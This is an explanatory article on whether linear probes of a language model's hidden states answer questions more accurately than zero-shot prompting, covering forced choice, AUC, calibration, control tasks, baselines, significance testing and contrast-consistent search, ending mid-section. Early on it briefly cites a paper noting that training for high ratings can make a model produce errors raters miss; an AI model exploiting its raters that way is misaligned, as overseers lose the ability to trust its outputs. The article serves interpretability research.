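# Zero-Shot Prompting and Probes of Internal Representations: Which Answers Questions More Accurately

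## Two ways to get an answer out of a language model

A language model is a neural network that continues text. The usual way to get its answer to a question is to type the question and read the reply. Researchers call this zero-shot prompting when the prompt contains no worked examples. Someone with access to the model's internals can instead record the numbers the model computes while processing the question, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the answer from them. Since 2022, a series of studies has reported that the probe is right more often than the reply, by margins ranging from almost nothing to tens of percentage points.

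The comparison matters because a model's replies may understate what someone could get out of it. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) points out that training on human writing can lead a model to repeat common misconceptions, and training for high ratings can lead it to make errors that the raters don't catch. The paper describes the result as a gap between what a model "knows" and what it "says", though researchers can only measure whether a classifier recovers the right answer from a model that wrote the wrong one. In one setting of *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe did so on 73.9% of the trials where the model had output a wrong answer, against about 2% for guessing. Benchmark scores are open to the same doubt, because they depend on how the tester extracts the answer. *Answer Matching Outperforms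 Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that multiple-choice scores agreed poorly with human grading, while checking free-form replies against a reference answer agreed almost perfectly.

### From the question to the reply

Take the question "Are cats mammals?", an example from Burns and colleagues. The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe what happens next in the standard design. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to every vector twice. An attention block adds information gathered from the token itself and the tokens before it, and a feedforward block adds the result of a calculation on that one token's vector:

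h(layer) = h(layer − 1) + attention + feedforward

A hidden state is the vector h for one token at one layer. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the hidden states of the last token in the prompt can draw on the whole question, including "cats" and "mammals".

The output layer multiplies the last token's hidden state from the final layer by a large matrix to produce one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The software that runs the model then picks the next token, either the most probable one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. A reply such as "Yes, cats are mammals." takes several passes through the model.

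### Reading the answer from the output

One way is to let the model write freely and then search its reply for an answer. The other is forced choice, which compares only the logits of the allowed answers at the position where the reply would begin and picks the answer with the highest.

Suppose the logit for "Yes" is 3.1 and the logit for "No" is 2.4. The difference, 0.7, is the logit margin. It is positive, so the forced-choice answer is "Yes". Softmax over just these two tokens gives

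e^3.1 / (e^3.1 + e^2.4) = 22.2 / (22.2 + 11.0) = 0.67

which is also what the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^−x), returns for x = 0.7. Some answers run to several tokens, and for those Burns and colleagues averaged the log-probabilities of the tokens.

The 0.67 is only the share of "Yes" in the combined probability of "Yes" and "No", and the model may be about to write something else. If the exponentiated logits of all other tokens summed to 300, "Yes" would have a probability of about 7% and "No" about 3%, and forced choice would still return 0.67. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case. The prompt quoted a multiple-choice question and then asked how many of a hundred readers would get it right, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the permitted answers. In one example Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, put nearly all its probability on the letter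 A, which answers the quoted question, and about five trillionths on the five permitted numbers combined. The scoring rule still computed a forecast from the probabilities of those five numbers. Across three Qwen3 models, such forecasts were no better than chance at separating the questions a reader got right from those it got wrong. They became modestly better than chance once the researchers supplied the opening words of the reply, so that a number was the natural next token.

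Free-text replies can fail to give an answer in the requested form. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave Qwen3-8B 1,200 logic problems and told it to reply with one word, YES or NO. In 113 cases the reply contained neither. With those counted as errors, free text scored 84.8% and forced choice 94.3%. A probe that got 94% of these problems right would therefore beat free text by about nine points but only roughly match forced choice. The smaller Qwen3-4B showed almost no difference (93.2% for free text, 92.3% for forced choice), so there is no standard correction to apply. A claim that a probe is more accurate than prompting is hard to interpret unless it specifies how the prompted answer was read.

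### The linear probe

Most of the probes in this literature are linear. They compute

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

where h is a hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number that shifts the result. With a toy hidden state of three numbers, h = (0.5, −1.2, 2.0), weights w = (1.0, 0.5, 0.4) and b = −0.3, the product w·h is 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.8 = 0.7. Adding b gives 0.4, and the sigmoid of 0.4 is 0.60. The probe answers "Yes" because 0.60 is above one half. Real hidden states usually have a thousand numbers or more, but the arithmetic is the same.

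Forced choice is almost exactly this kind of calculation. Villuri and colleagues point out that the logit margin is also a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, in this case the final one. Its weights are the output layer's weights for "Yes" minus its weights for "No". A probe and a forced choice can therefore both be linear readings of the same vector. The model's own training sets the weights for forced choice, whereas the researcher sets the probe's weights and can also read a different layer and use a different threshold.

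That freedom means researchers have to choose which hidden state to read. Burns and colleagues used the last token at the last layer by default. *LUMOS* (2026), a study of what models retain from their training data, fitted a separate probe at every layer and kept the one that did best on a development set, a group of questions reserved for such choices. The choice of layer can greatly affect accuracy. In Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model that Villuri and colleagues tested, probe accuracy was little better than chance up to layer 4 and levelled off at around layer 16.

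The input text also varies between probes. Some probes read the model's internal state after the question alone. *LUMOS* followed the question with a candidate answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes", and used the probe to classify that answer as correct or incorrect.

Da Ros, Di Gaspero and Roitero (2025), in *Behavior and Representation in Open-Weight Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization*, divide a probing experiment into three stages: running inputs through a model with fixed weights and collecting the hidden states, training the probe on those states, and testing it on new inputs. A supervised probe is trained on questions paired with their correct answers. Logistic regression, a standard way to fit the probe, adjusts w and b until p is high when the correct answer is "Yes" and low when it is "No", usually with a penalty on large weights.

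The penalty and the unseen test questions are there for the same reason. A thousand adjustable weights can fit a few hundred questions almost perfectly without having picked up anything that carries over to new ones. How strict the test is depends on what the researchers hold back:

- *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) uses the simplest split, with 90% of ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, for training and 10% for testing.
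- In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), many hidden states come from a single question and resemble one another, so the researchers kept each question's states together, all in training or all in testing.
- Villuri and colleagues built their logic problems from 30 proof structures, trained on 29 and tested on the one left out, and repeated this for each structure.

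Villuri and colleagues also chose the layer using only the training structures. Choosing the layer that scores best on the test questions would inflate the probe's score, although in their data the two procedures gave results within 0.001 of each other.

An unsupervised probe is trained on questions without their answers, so it has to be fitted to something other than labels. Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), in which they wrote each question out twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No", and looked for weights that classified exactly one of the two as true. They also trained a supervised probe on the same data and treated it as a ceiling because it had labels. Zero-shot prompting uses no labelled examples either, so the unsupervised probe is the closer match to it. When a supervised probe is more accurate than prompting, the labels may explain part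 of the difference.

### Accuracy and AUC

Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly. It depends on a threshold, with "Yes" assigned when the margin is above zero or, for a probe, when p is above one half. AUC, which many papers write as AUROC, depends only on the order of the scores. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true item scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ordering.

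The two can come far apart. Suppose a model judges eight statements, four of them true, and produces these logit margins:

| | Margins (Yes minus No) |
|---|---|
| True statements | 2.1, 1.8, 1.5, 0.9 |
| False statements | 1.2, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 |

Every margin is positive, so the model answers "Yes" eight times and gets four right, which is 50% accuracy, the same as chance. The true statement has the higher margin in 15 of the 16 possible pairs of a true and a false statement (the exception is a true statement at 0.9 and a false one at 1.2), so the AUC is 15/16, or 0.94. Moving the threshold from 0 to 0.85 would raise accuracy to seven out of eight.

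This happens in real models. Villuri and colleagues showed Qwen3-0.6B 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid, and the model answered YES to every one, for an accuracy of exactly 50%. Its logit margins had an AUC of 0.887, and a probe on its hidden states had an AUC of 0.964. The 0.964 can't be compared directly with the 50%, because one is an AUC and the other is an accuracy. The probe's accuracy was 89.8%, nearly 40 points above the model's, but its AUC was less than 0.08 above that of the logit margins. Both comparisons are correct, but readers will get quite a different idea of how much the probe added depending on which one they see.

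AUC is useful when one outcome is much more common than the other. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States* predict whether copying a hidden state from a written chain of reasoning into a run without reasoning will produce the right answer. With Llama 3.1 8B, it does so for only 17% of states on average. A probe that always predicted failure would be 83% accurate despite having learned nothing, but its AUC would be 0.5.

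### Who can read what

All of this depends on what the model's owner lets other people see. There are three levels of access.

| Level | For "Are cats mammals?" | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Text | "Yes, cats are mammals." | Every user |
| Logits | Yes 3.1, No 2.4 | Users of open-weight models, and users of some commercial models in part |
| Hidden states | One vector per token per layer | The developer, and anyone running an open-weight model |

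The model computes the logits from the final hidden state, and the logits determine the forced choice. These steps can lose information but cannot add any, so the best possible method of predicting answers from the hidden states would be at least as accurate as forced choice. An actual probe can be less accurate than forced choice because it is fitted to a limited number of questions.

Commercial providers that give access to the middle level usually return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the softmax output. These are enough to compute the margin if both answer tokens are on the short list the provider returns, because the softmax total cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from the other. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes an option to return up to five of the most likely tokens at each position. By the time of *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning, OpenAI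 returned twenty for GPT-4o, while Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5 and the reasoning models in the study returned no log-probabilities.

Only some of the newest models give developers access to log-probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can request them only with the model's reasoning switched off. They can do this with GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not with GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model in the family. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which describes a layer for calling Claude with OpenAI's software, lists the log-probability settings as "Ignored".

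Outsiders can access hidden states only in open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download and run. This limits what independent researchers can test. Villuri and colleagues tested models with up to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Da Ros and colleagues tested models with up to 120 billion and left out commercial models, partly because of cost and partly because a provider can change its model in the middle of a study. For now, only the developers of the strongest commercial models can check whether those models show the same gap between probe and reply.

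## Where a gain can come from and how to measure it

In a forced choice, everything the model has computed about a question comes down to one number, the logit margin. In terms of the final hidden state h, it is

m = u·h

where u stands for the output weights for "Yes" minus those for "No". The answer depends only on the sign of m, so information can get lost both in forming m and in taking its sign.

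If hidden states had just two numbers and u = (1, 0), questions with h = (2, 3) and h = (2, −3) would both have a margin of 2. No rule applied to the margin could tell them apart, even if their correct answers differ. A probe with weights (0, 1) could, because it gives 3 for one and −3 for the other. Taking the sign of the margin discards more information, since margins of 2 and 0.1 both become "Yes" and the answers alone don't show that one was close. Villuri and colleagues cite a 1953 theorem by the statistician David Blackwell to explain why such steps can't add information.

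The theorem applies to the final hidden state. It gives no guarantee for a probe on a middle layer, because later layers do more computation and can bring in information from earlier tokens.

### Three ways for a forced choice to fail

Suppose a model's answers are no better than coin flips. Villuri and colleagues separate three explanations by comparing the AUC of the margin with the AUC of a probe:

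- The threshold is in the wrong place. The margin has a high AUC, but nearly every margin lies on the same side of zero. Subtracting one number from all the margins would repair the answers.
- The output direction misses the answer. The margin has an AUC near 0.5 and the probe has a high one, as in the example with u = (1, 0). Only someone with access to the hidden states can recover the answer.
- There is nothing to read. Both AUCs are low and about equal, and neither a new threshold nor a probe helps.

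A misplaced threshold can do a surprising amount of damage. Assume that the margins of true and false statements follow two normal distributions with the same spread, and that their averages lie d standard deviations apart. The difference between a random true margin and a random false one then has an average of d and a standard deviation of √2. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution,

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

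best accuracy = Φ(d / 2)

The second formula holds because the best threshold is halfway between the averages, d/2 from each. For Qwen3-0.6B, the model that answered YES to all 1,200 logic problems, Villuri and colleagues measured d = 1.72. With this value, the formulas give an AUC of 0.888 and an accuracy of 80.5%. The measured AUC was 0.887, and the measured accuracy was 81.0% with a threshold fitted on other problems, so the normal curves are a good approximation here.

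As the threshold moves away from the halfway point, accuracy falls steeply but the AUC stays at 0.888. The threshold offset in this table is the distance between the average margin and the threshold, in standard deviations of all the margins taken together.

| Threshold offset | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80.5% |
| 0.5 | 75.8% |
| 1 | 65.4% |
| 2 | 51.9% |
| 4.6 | 50.0% |

The last row shows the offset that Villuri and colleagues found in Qwen3-0.6B. Even the false statements had margins so far above zero that the normal curves put almost none of them below it.

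A real gain can have more than one cause. Along the best probe direction in the same model, the two groups were 2.28 standard deviations apart, which by the same formula allows 87.3% accuracy. On these assumptions, a probe would beat the model's answers by about 37 points. Moving the threshold accounts for 30 of those points, and anyone who can see the logits could do that without a probe. Only the other 7 come from reading a better direction.

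There is some evidence that the output direction can miss the answer on multiple-choice questions too. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model would choose. Both could predict their targets from the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and their predictions often differed. But the first probe was trained on correct answers, which could also explain the difference.

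A failed linear probe can't prove that a model's internal representations lack the relevant information. In *MedProb*, a study of questions about medical images, Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios (2026) point out that the information may be spread over several layers or stored in a form that a weighted sum can't pick up.

### What a probe learns from its labels

A supervised probe can also gain by learning the task itself. A hidden state encodes the question as well as any answer the model has computed, so the probe can learn from labels which features of a question tend to go with which answer. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the hidden state preserves all of the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it.

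The logic problems show how this happens. Villuri and colleagues deleted the premises from the problems and trained a probe on Qwen3-0.6B's hidden states. Without the premises, it is impossible to tell whether a conclusion follows, yet the probe still reached an AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 when the premises were included. Many of the false conclusions were negated versions of true ones, and a negated sentence often looks implausible on its own. When the false conclusion rearranged the roles in a true one, the AUC fell to 0.592 without the premises but was 0.915 with them.

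Hewitt and Liang wanted to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Their probes read the hidden states of ELMo, a language model from 2018, and assigned each word one of 45 parts of speech. In their control task, every word in the vocabulary had a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. These tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe has to memorise each word's tag.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A small neural network probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity, which is 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network. The network's score on the real tags is much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's, even though the two are nearly equal, because the network could memorise almost any set of tags.

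Control tasks are hard to carry over to question answering. Belinkov (2021) notes in the review *Probing Classifiers* that they suit properties of single words. Words recur, so a memorised tag is useful in a new sentence, but a test question normally appears only once. A probe trained on random answers would therefore score about 50% on new questions, however well it memorised the old ones.

One way to check whether a probe relies only on an obvious clue is to shuffle the labels within groups that share that clue. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, hidden states from early in a chain of reasoning led to the right answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do fairly well just by recognising the position. The researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position and retrained the probes. The original probes had higher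 AUCs than the retrained ones in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they were using information besides position.

Researchers disagree about what selectivity proves. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states encode the property. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) is more sceptical. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.5% accuracy on random tags. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, that made it the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. The paper argues that even when the labels are random, the probe may not have done all the learning. That seems right to the extent that a hidden state already identifies its word, since this makes any fixed assignment of tags to words easier to learn.

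### Decodable does not mean used

A probe can pass all of these controls and still detect information the model never uses. Belinkov attributes this to researchers training the model first and the probe afterwards, without testing whether the model relies on what the probe finds. His review describes an experiment in which a property was the same in every training example, so learning it could not help the model with its task. Probes could sometimes still predict the property from the model's hidden states.

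Testing whether a model uses a property requires changing its hidden states and observing the effect on its output. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes an early version of this test by Elazar and colleagues. They used a linear probe to find the direction that encodes a property, removed that direction from the hidden states, and measured how much the model's performance changed.

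*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) did something similar with a true/false probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google. The researchers broke the hidden states down into features, which are components that recur across many texts, and removed equal-sized groups of them. Removing features that both the probe and the model's output depended on flipped up to 27% of the answers. Removing features that only the probe depended on flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%.

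None of this lowers the probe's accuracy, so someone who only wants more right answers can ignore it. It matters for the claim that the model computed the answer but did not output it.

### A list of baselines

The probe gain is the probe's accuracy minus that of a stated output baseline, so a weaker baseline produces a larger gain. The table lists the usual comparisons, including some that concern the probe itself, and the explanation each one rules out if the probe is still more accurate.

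| Comparison | What the researcher does | Explanation it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Compares only the permitted answers | The reply was in the wrong format |
| Calibrated zero-shot | Moves the decision threshold | The model favours one answer |
| Corrected option scores | Allows for how common each wording is | The right option had unusual wording |
| Few-shot prompt | Adds worked examples to the prompt | The prompt did not make the task clear |
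| Fine-tuning | Trains the model on the probe's labels | Only the probe had labels |
| Random direction | Gives the probe random weights | Any direction would do as well |
| Untrained model | Fits the probe to a network with random weights | The model's training made no difference |
| Control task | Trains the probe on random labels | The probe memorised its examples |
| Text-only classifier | Trains a classifier on the words alone | The wording gives the answer away |

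### Calibrating the output

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) showed how much a threshold can matter in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. With one prompt for judging whether a text was positive or negative, the model answered "Positive" far too often. Raising the probability required for that answer from 0.50 to 0.68 would have brought accuracy to 94%. They traced such biases to answers that are frequent in the prompt, close to its end, or common in the training text. Only the last of these biases can occur without worked examples in the prompt. In a zero-shot test with 14 equally frequent topics, GPT-3 chose "book" eleven times as often as "artist".

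Finding the best threshold normally takes labelled questions. Zhao and colleagues avoided needing them by replacing the text with "N/A", reasoning that an input without content should make both answers equally likely. With one prompt, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% chance of being positive. They divided every later probability for "Positive" by 0.618 and every one for "Negative" by 0.382. A text rated 60% positive then scores 0.97 for "Positive" and 1.05 for "Negative", so the answer changes to "Negative". With two possible answers, this is the same as subtracting the margin for "N/A" from every other margin.

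The method depends on "N/A" being neutral, and sometimes it isn't. *Batch Calibration* (2023) found that when the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, a model may treat two copies of "N/A" as a sentence that follows from itself. On the logic problems of Villuri and colleagues, this kind of calibration raised accuracy only from 50% to 55.9%, and the estimated threshold shifted by two standard deviations depending on the placeholder. A researcher who sees little improvement with "N/A" and concludes that the original threshold was fine could be badly wrong.

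Burns and colleagues used a simpler rule: they moved the threshold until half of the answers were "Yes". This improved zero-shot accuracy by about 5 points on average. The rule needs no individual labels, but it assumes that half of the correct answers are "Yes". If 70% were "Yes", even a model that ranked every question perfectly would get 20% of them wrong.

The direction of the bias has to be measured for each model. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models strongly preferred "Yes" and others "No". *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) ran 1.35 million trials on ten frontier models, separating the model's verdict from the word it used and the order of the options. It found widespread biases from the form of the answer, in a mix that differed between models.

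### Scoring answers that compete for probability

When answers have more than one word, a correct option can also score below a wrong one because of its wording. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "A human wants to submerge himself in water, what should he use?", with the options "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". A model may assign most of its probability to "Bathtub", a good answer that is not on the list. "Whirlpool bath" means nearly the same thing but gets very little probability because it is a rare phrase. A common but wrong option such as "Cup" can then score higher.

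Their correction asks how much more likely the question makes each option:

score = P(option | question) / P(option | a short neutral prompt)

The neutral prompt for this dataset was "? the answer is:". Suppose "Whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.0004 after the question and 0.00001 after the neutral prompt, while "Cup" has 0.002 and 0.001. "Cup" is five times as likely after the question, but dividing the first probability by the second gives "Whirlpool bath" a score of 40 and "Cup" a score of 2. With a fixed pair of answers such as "Yes" and "No", the correction only shifts the threshold, so it is another form of calibration.

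Holtzman and colleagues compared this score with two ordinary option likelihoods: the total probability of each option, and its average log-probability per token, which stops long options from losing just because they are long. The results for the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, include these (accuracy in %):

| Dataset | Total probability | Average per token | Corrected score |
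|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

Within each row, the model and questions are the same. On OpenBookQA, changing the scoring rule adds almost 25 points, which would be a large gain for a probe. No rule is best everywhere, so a study that uses only one can easily understate how much information the output contains.

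They also tried a score that ignores the question. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, this score gives the same answer every time. For a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters, it got 62.2% right, while the score that used the question got 58.5%. A probe that reached 62% on BoolQ would have a positive gain, but it might have learned only which answer was more common.

Some probes judge whether an answer the model has already given is correct. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compares such probes with three baselines taken from the model's output. The first is how spread out the next-token probabilities are while the model writes. The second is how often three randomly sampled answers agree with the model's most likely answer. The third is the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" when the model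 is prompted to judge whether the answer is correct. Calibration matters for the third baseline too, because it is a logit margin passed through the sigmoid function.

### Giving the output side labels too

Few-shot prompts give the model some of the help that a supervised probe gets, but their results are unpredictable. Zhao and colleagues found that reordering the same four examples could raise a small GPT-3 model's accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. A probe may also have far more examples than a typical few-shot prompt contains. Nourbakhsh and colleagues used up to 1,000.

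Fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's own weights on labelled questions, is a closer match. Nourbakhsh and colleagues fine-tuned two models on the full training set of each benchmark, then trained probes on the fine-tuned models with 1,000 of the same questions. The probes averaged 84.7% on SLAKE, which covers medical scans, and 70.3% on VQA-RAD, which covers radiology. The fine-tuned models' replies averaged 79.5% and 59.5%. On PATH-VQA, which covers pathology, fine-tuning raised the replies to about the probes' accuracy.

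This is good evidence that labels don't explain the whole gain, but the fine-tuning may not have worked very well. The 59.5% on VQA-RAD is lower than the 65.0% that InternVL3-1B, with only a billion parameters, scored in the same paper without fine-tuning. Better-tuned models could narrow the gap.

### Checking the probe's side

Random directions are a useful check on probes that have no labels. The researcher draws the weights at random instead of training them, then scores the result like any other probe. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compared one chosen direction in an image-and-text model with 22 random ones. The comparison helped because a probe free to use every direction scored 100% at all 32 layers, so it couldn't show where in the model anything special was happening.

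A stronger check is to fit the probe to an untrained network, whose hidden states come from random weights. Belinkov reports that probes can extract a significant amount of information even from such networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. It warns that probing and related methods can likewise produce plausible findings in networks with random weights.

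A text-only classifier is probably the most important check on a supervised probe. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), the task was to classify the capabilities that a request to a language model calls for. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B got 94.0% right, and the same model prompted with four examples got 68.0%. A classifier that only counted the words in the request, without using Llama, got 83.3%. Labels and vocabulary were therefore enough for about 15 of the 26 points by which the probes beat prompting. On 220 requests with misleading wording, accuracy fell to 60.5% for the probes and 38.6% for the word counts, so the hidden states did contain information beyond word counts.

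Nourbakhsh and colleagues made a similar check by replacing the images with black rectangles. On VQA-RAD, a probe trained on Llama-3.2-11B-Vision without the images scored 68.4%, while the model's prompted replies, with the images, scored 68.1%. The probe therefore needed only labels and question text to match prompting. With the images, the probe scored 76.0%, and pairing each question with the wrong image lowered its score to 65.8%.

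In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), even the length of a programming task predicted better than chance whether the model's first attempt would work. The researchers therefore fitted a straight line relating prompt length to each of the hidden state's 2,560 numbers and subtracted the part that length explained. They also required the probe to predict success better than length alone did.

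When a probe judges text that the model has written, the baseline should have access to that text. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used pairs of partly written answers to the same question, one that ended up right and one that ended up wrong. On held-out pairs from its second set of questions, the probe scored the right one higher 74.0% of the time. DeBERTa, a smaller language model that the author trained on the visible text, did so 71.9% of the time. Over all the pairs in that set, the figure was 73.8% for both.

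### Choosing settings on the test questions

Every probe requires choices, such as which layer to use, and so does every prompt. Choosing the settings that score highest on the test set inflates the reported accuracy. Suppose ten settings all have a true accuracy of 80%. On 400 questions, each measured accuracy has a standard deviation of about 2 points, and if the settings' errors are independent, the highest of the ten will be about 3 points too high on average. Probes on neighbouring layers make many of the same mistakes, so choosing among them usually inflates accuracy less.

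Accuracy varies more with the choice of prompt. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) compared prompts chosen using only the training examples with the prompt that did best on held-out questions, which was 5 to 7 points more accurate on average. A study will overstate the gain from a probe if it uses the best layer but an average prompt, and understate it if it searches for the best prompt but not the best layer. Nourbakhsh and colleagues avoided this problem for layers by choosing them on a separate validation set.

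*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) took two other useful precautions. It asked models whether one thing causes another and then asked the reverse, and it put both versions of each question in the same set, either training or test. It also took the probe's answer and the model's own answer from the same run, so the prompt could not cause a difference between them.

CCS, an unsupervised probe, looks for weights that put the two halves of each contrast pair on opposite sides, but its training doesn't determine which side is "true". Burns and colleagues calculated the test accuracy both ways and reported the higher figure, although they also described a way to choose the "true" side without labels. If one choice gives 46%, the other gives 54%, so the reported accuracy can't fall below 50%.

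When a probe's average accuracy is 50%, reporting the better labelling gives 50 plus the size of the deviation from 50. If the deviations follow a normal distribution, their average size is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times the standard deviation. Most of the datasets in the study had 400 test questions, for which chance alone gives a standard deviation of √(0.25/400), or 2.5 points. Choosing the better labelling therefore adds 2 points on average.

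The real spread can be much wider than that. For example, a direction that tracks sentence length might agree with the correct answers 62% of the time on one dataset and 38% on another. If accuracies vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points, a useless probe will average 58% when the better labelling is chosen each time. This choice adds almost nothing for a probe that is right 75% of the time, because the reverse labelling would score only 25%. Near chance, though, a fair comparison uses random directions that get the same choice of labelling. Prompting involves no such choice, so a model that scores 42% is reported at 42%.

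### Testing whether the difference is real

A probe and an output baseline usually answer the same questions, which makes the comparison more precise if the test takes it into account. McNemar's test uses only the questions on which one method is right and the other wrong. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), which applies it to two ways of scoring a model's output, gives the reason: questions on which both methods succeed or both fail carry no information about a difference between them. If the probe alone is right b times and the baseline alone is right c times, then

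z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

and a z beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the usual 5% level.

Suppose the probe gains 4 percentage points on 400 questions, which is 16 more right answers. How convincing this gain is depends on how often the two methods disagree.

| | 60 disagreements | 120 disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Only the probe right | 38 | 68 |
| Only the baseline right | 22 | 52 |
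| z | 2.07 | 1.46 |
| Probability of a gap this large by chance | 4% | 14% |

The same 4-point gain is significant in one column and not in the other, and even the significant result depends on the version of the test. The version in the Ukrainian study subtracts 1 from the difference before dividing, which lowers z from 2.07 to 1.94, just below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level.

A result that isn't significant may only mean the test was too small. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) showed that the chance of detecting a real difference depends on the number of questions, the size of the difference and how often the methods disagree. By the standard formula, a test needs about 730 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 4-point gain if the methods disagree on 15% of the questions, and about 1,470 if they disagree on 30%. Many comparisons with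 a few hundred test questions therefore can't reliably detect a gain of this size on one dataset.

These calculations also assume that the questions are independent. Ten questions about one passage, or one question in nine different wordings, contain less information than the same number of unrelated questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating the uncertainty from paired differences and treating related questions as clusters. Villuri and colleagues did the equivalent when they estimated their margins of error by resampling whole proof structures instead of individual problems.

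Testing many combinations of models and datasets increases the chance of false positives. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six models on 1,497 shared questions and found that claims about which model was better held up only after accounting for both the pairing of answers by question and the number of comparisons. A study with six models and ten datasets makes 60 comparisons between probe and output. If the two were equally accurate everywhere, about three comparisons would still be significant at the 5% level by chance. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by 60, which raises the required z from 1.96 to about 3.3.

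## Benchmark comparisons without labels

In December 2022, Burns and colleagues published the first systematic comparison between prompting and a probe trained without labels. On average over five models and ten datasets, the probe answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for calibrated zero-shot prompting. These numbers are now mostly of historical interest because the models are several generations old, but later studies still use the method as their standard unsupervised probe.

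### How contrast-consistent search works

CCS uses contrast pairs, in which the same question appears with two opposite answers. It trains a probe to classify exactly one answer in each pair as true, in the hope that the probe will also separate true answers from false ones.

For the review "I loved this movie", both halves of the pair ask whether the sentiment is positive or negative, but one ends in "positive" and the other in "negative". The researchers run the model on both and record the hidden states of the last tokens, h⁺ and h⁻ respectively.

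The two hidden states differ partly because one text is true and the other false, which is what the probe should detect. They also differ because the texts end in different words. A probe that only recognised the last word would pass every later step, since it would call exactly one half of each pair true. To remove this clue, Burns and colleagues subtract the average of each group and work with

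h⁺ − μ⁺ and h⁻ − μ⁻

where μ⁺ is the mean of h⁺ over all questions and μ⁻ is the mean of h⁻.

Imagine one number in the hidden state that takes these values:

| | True text | False text |
|---|---|---|
| Ends in "Yes" | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| Ends in "No" | 1.2 | 0.8 |

If half of the right answers are "Yes", the means are 5 for texts ending in "Yes" and 1 for texts ending in "No". Subtracting each group's mean leaves 0.2 for every true text and −0.2 for every false one, regardless of which word it ends in. If the right answer were always "Yes", the means would be 5.2 and 0.8, and the subtraction would leave 0 for every text. Burns and colleagues avoided this problem by balancing the answers in every dataset.

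A linear probe then computes the probability that each text is true, p⁺ for one half and p⁻ for the other, using the same weights for both. Training minimises the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs:

consistency loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

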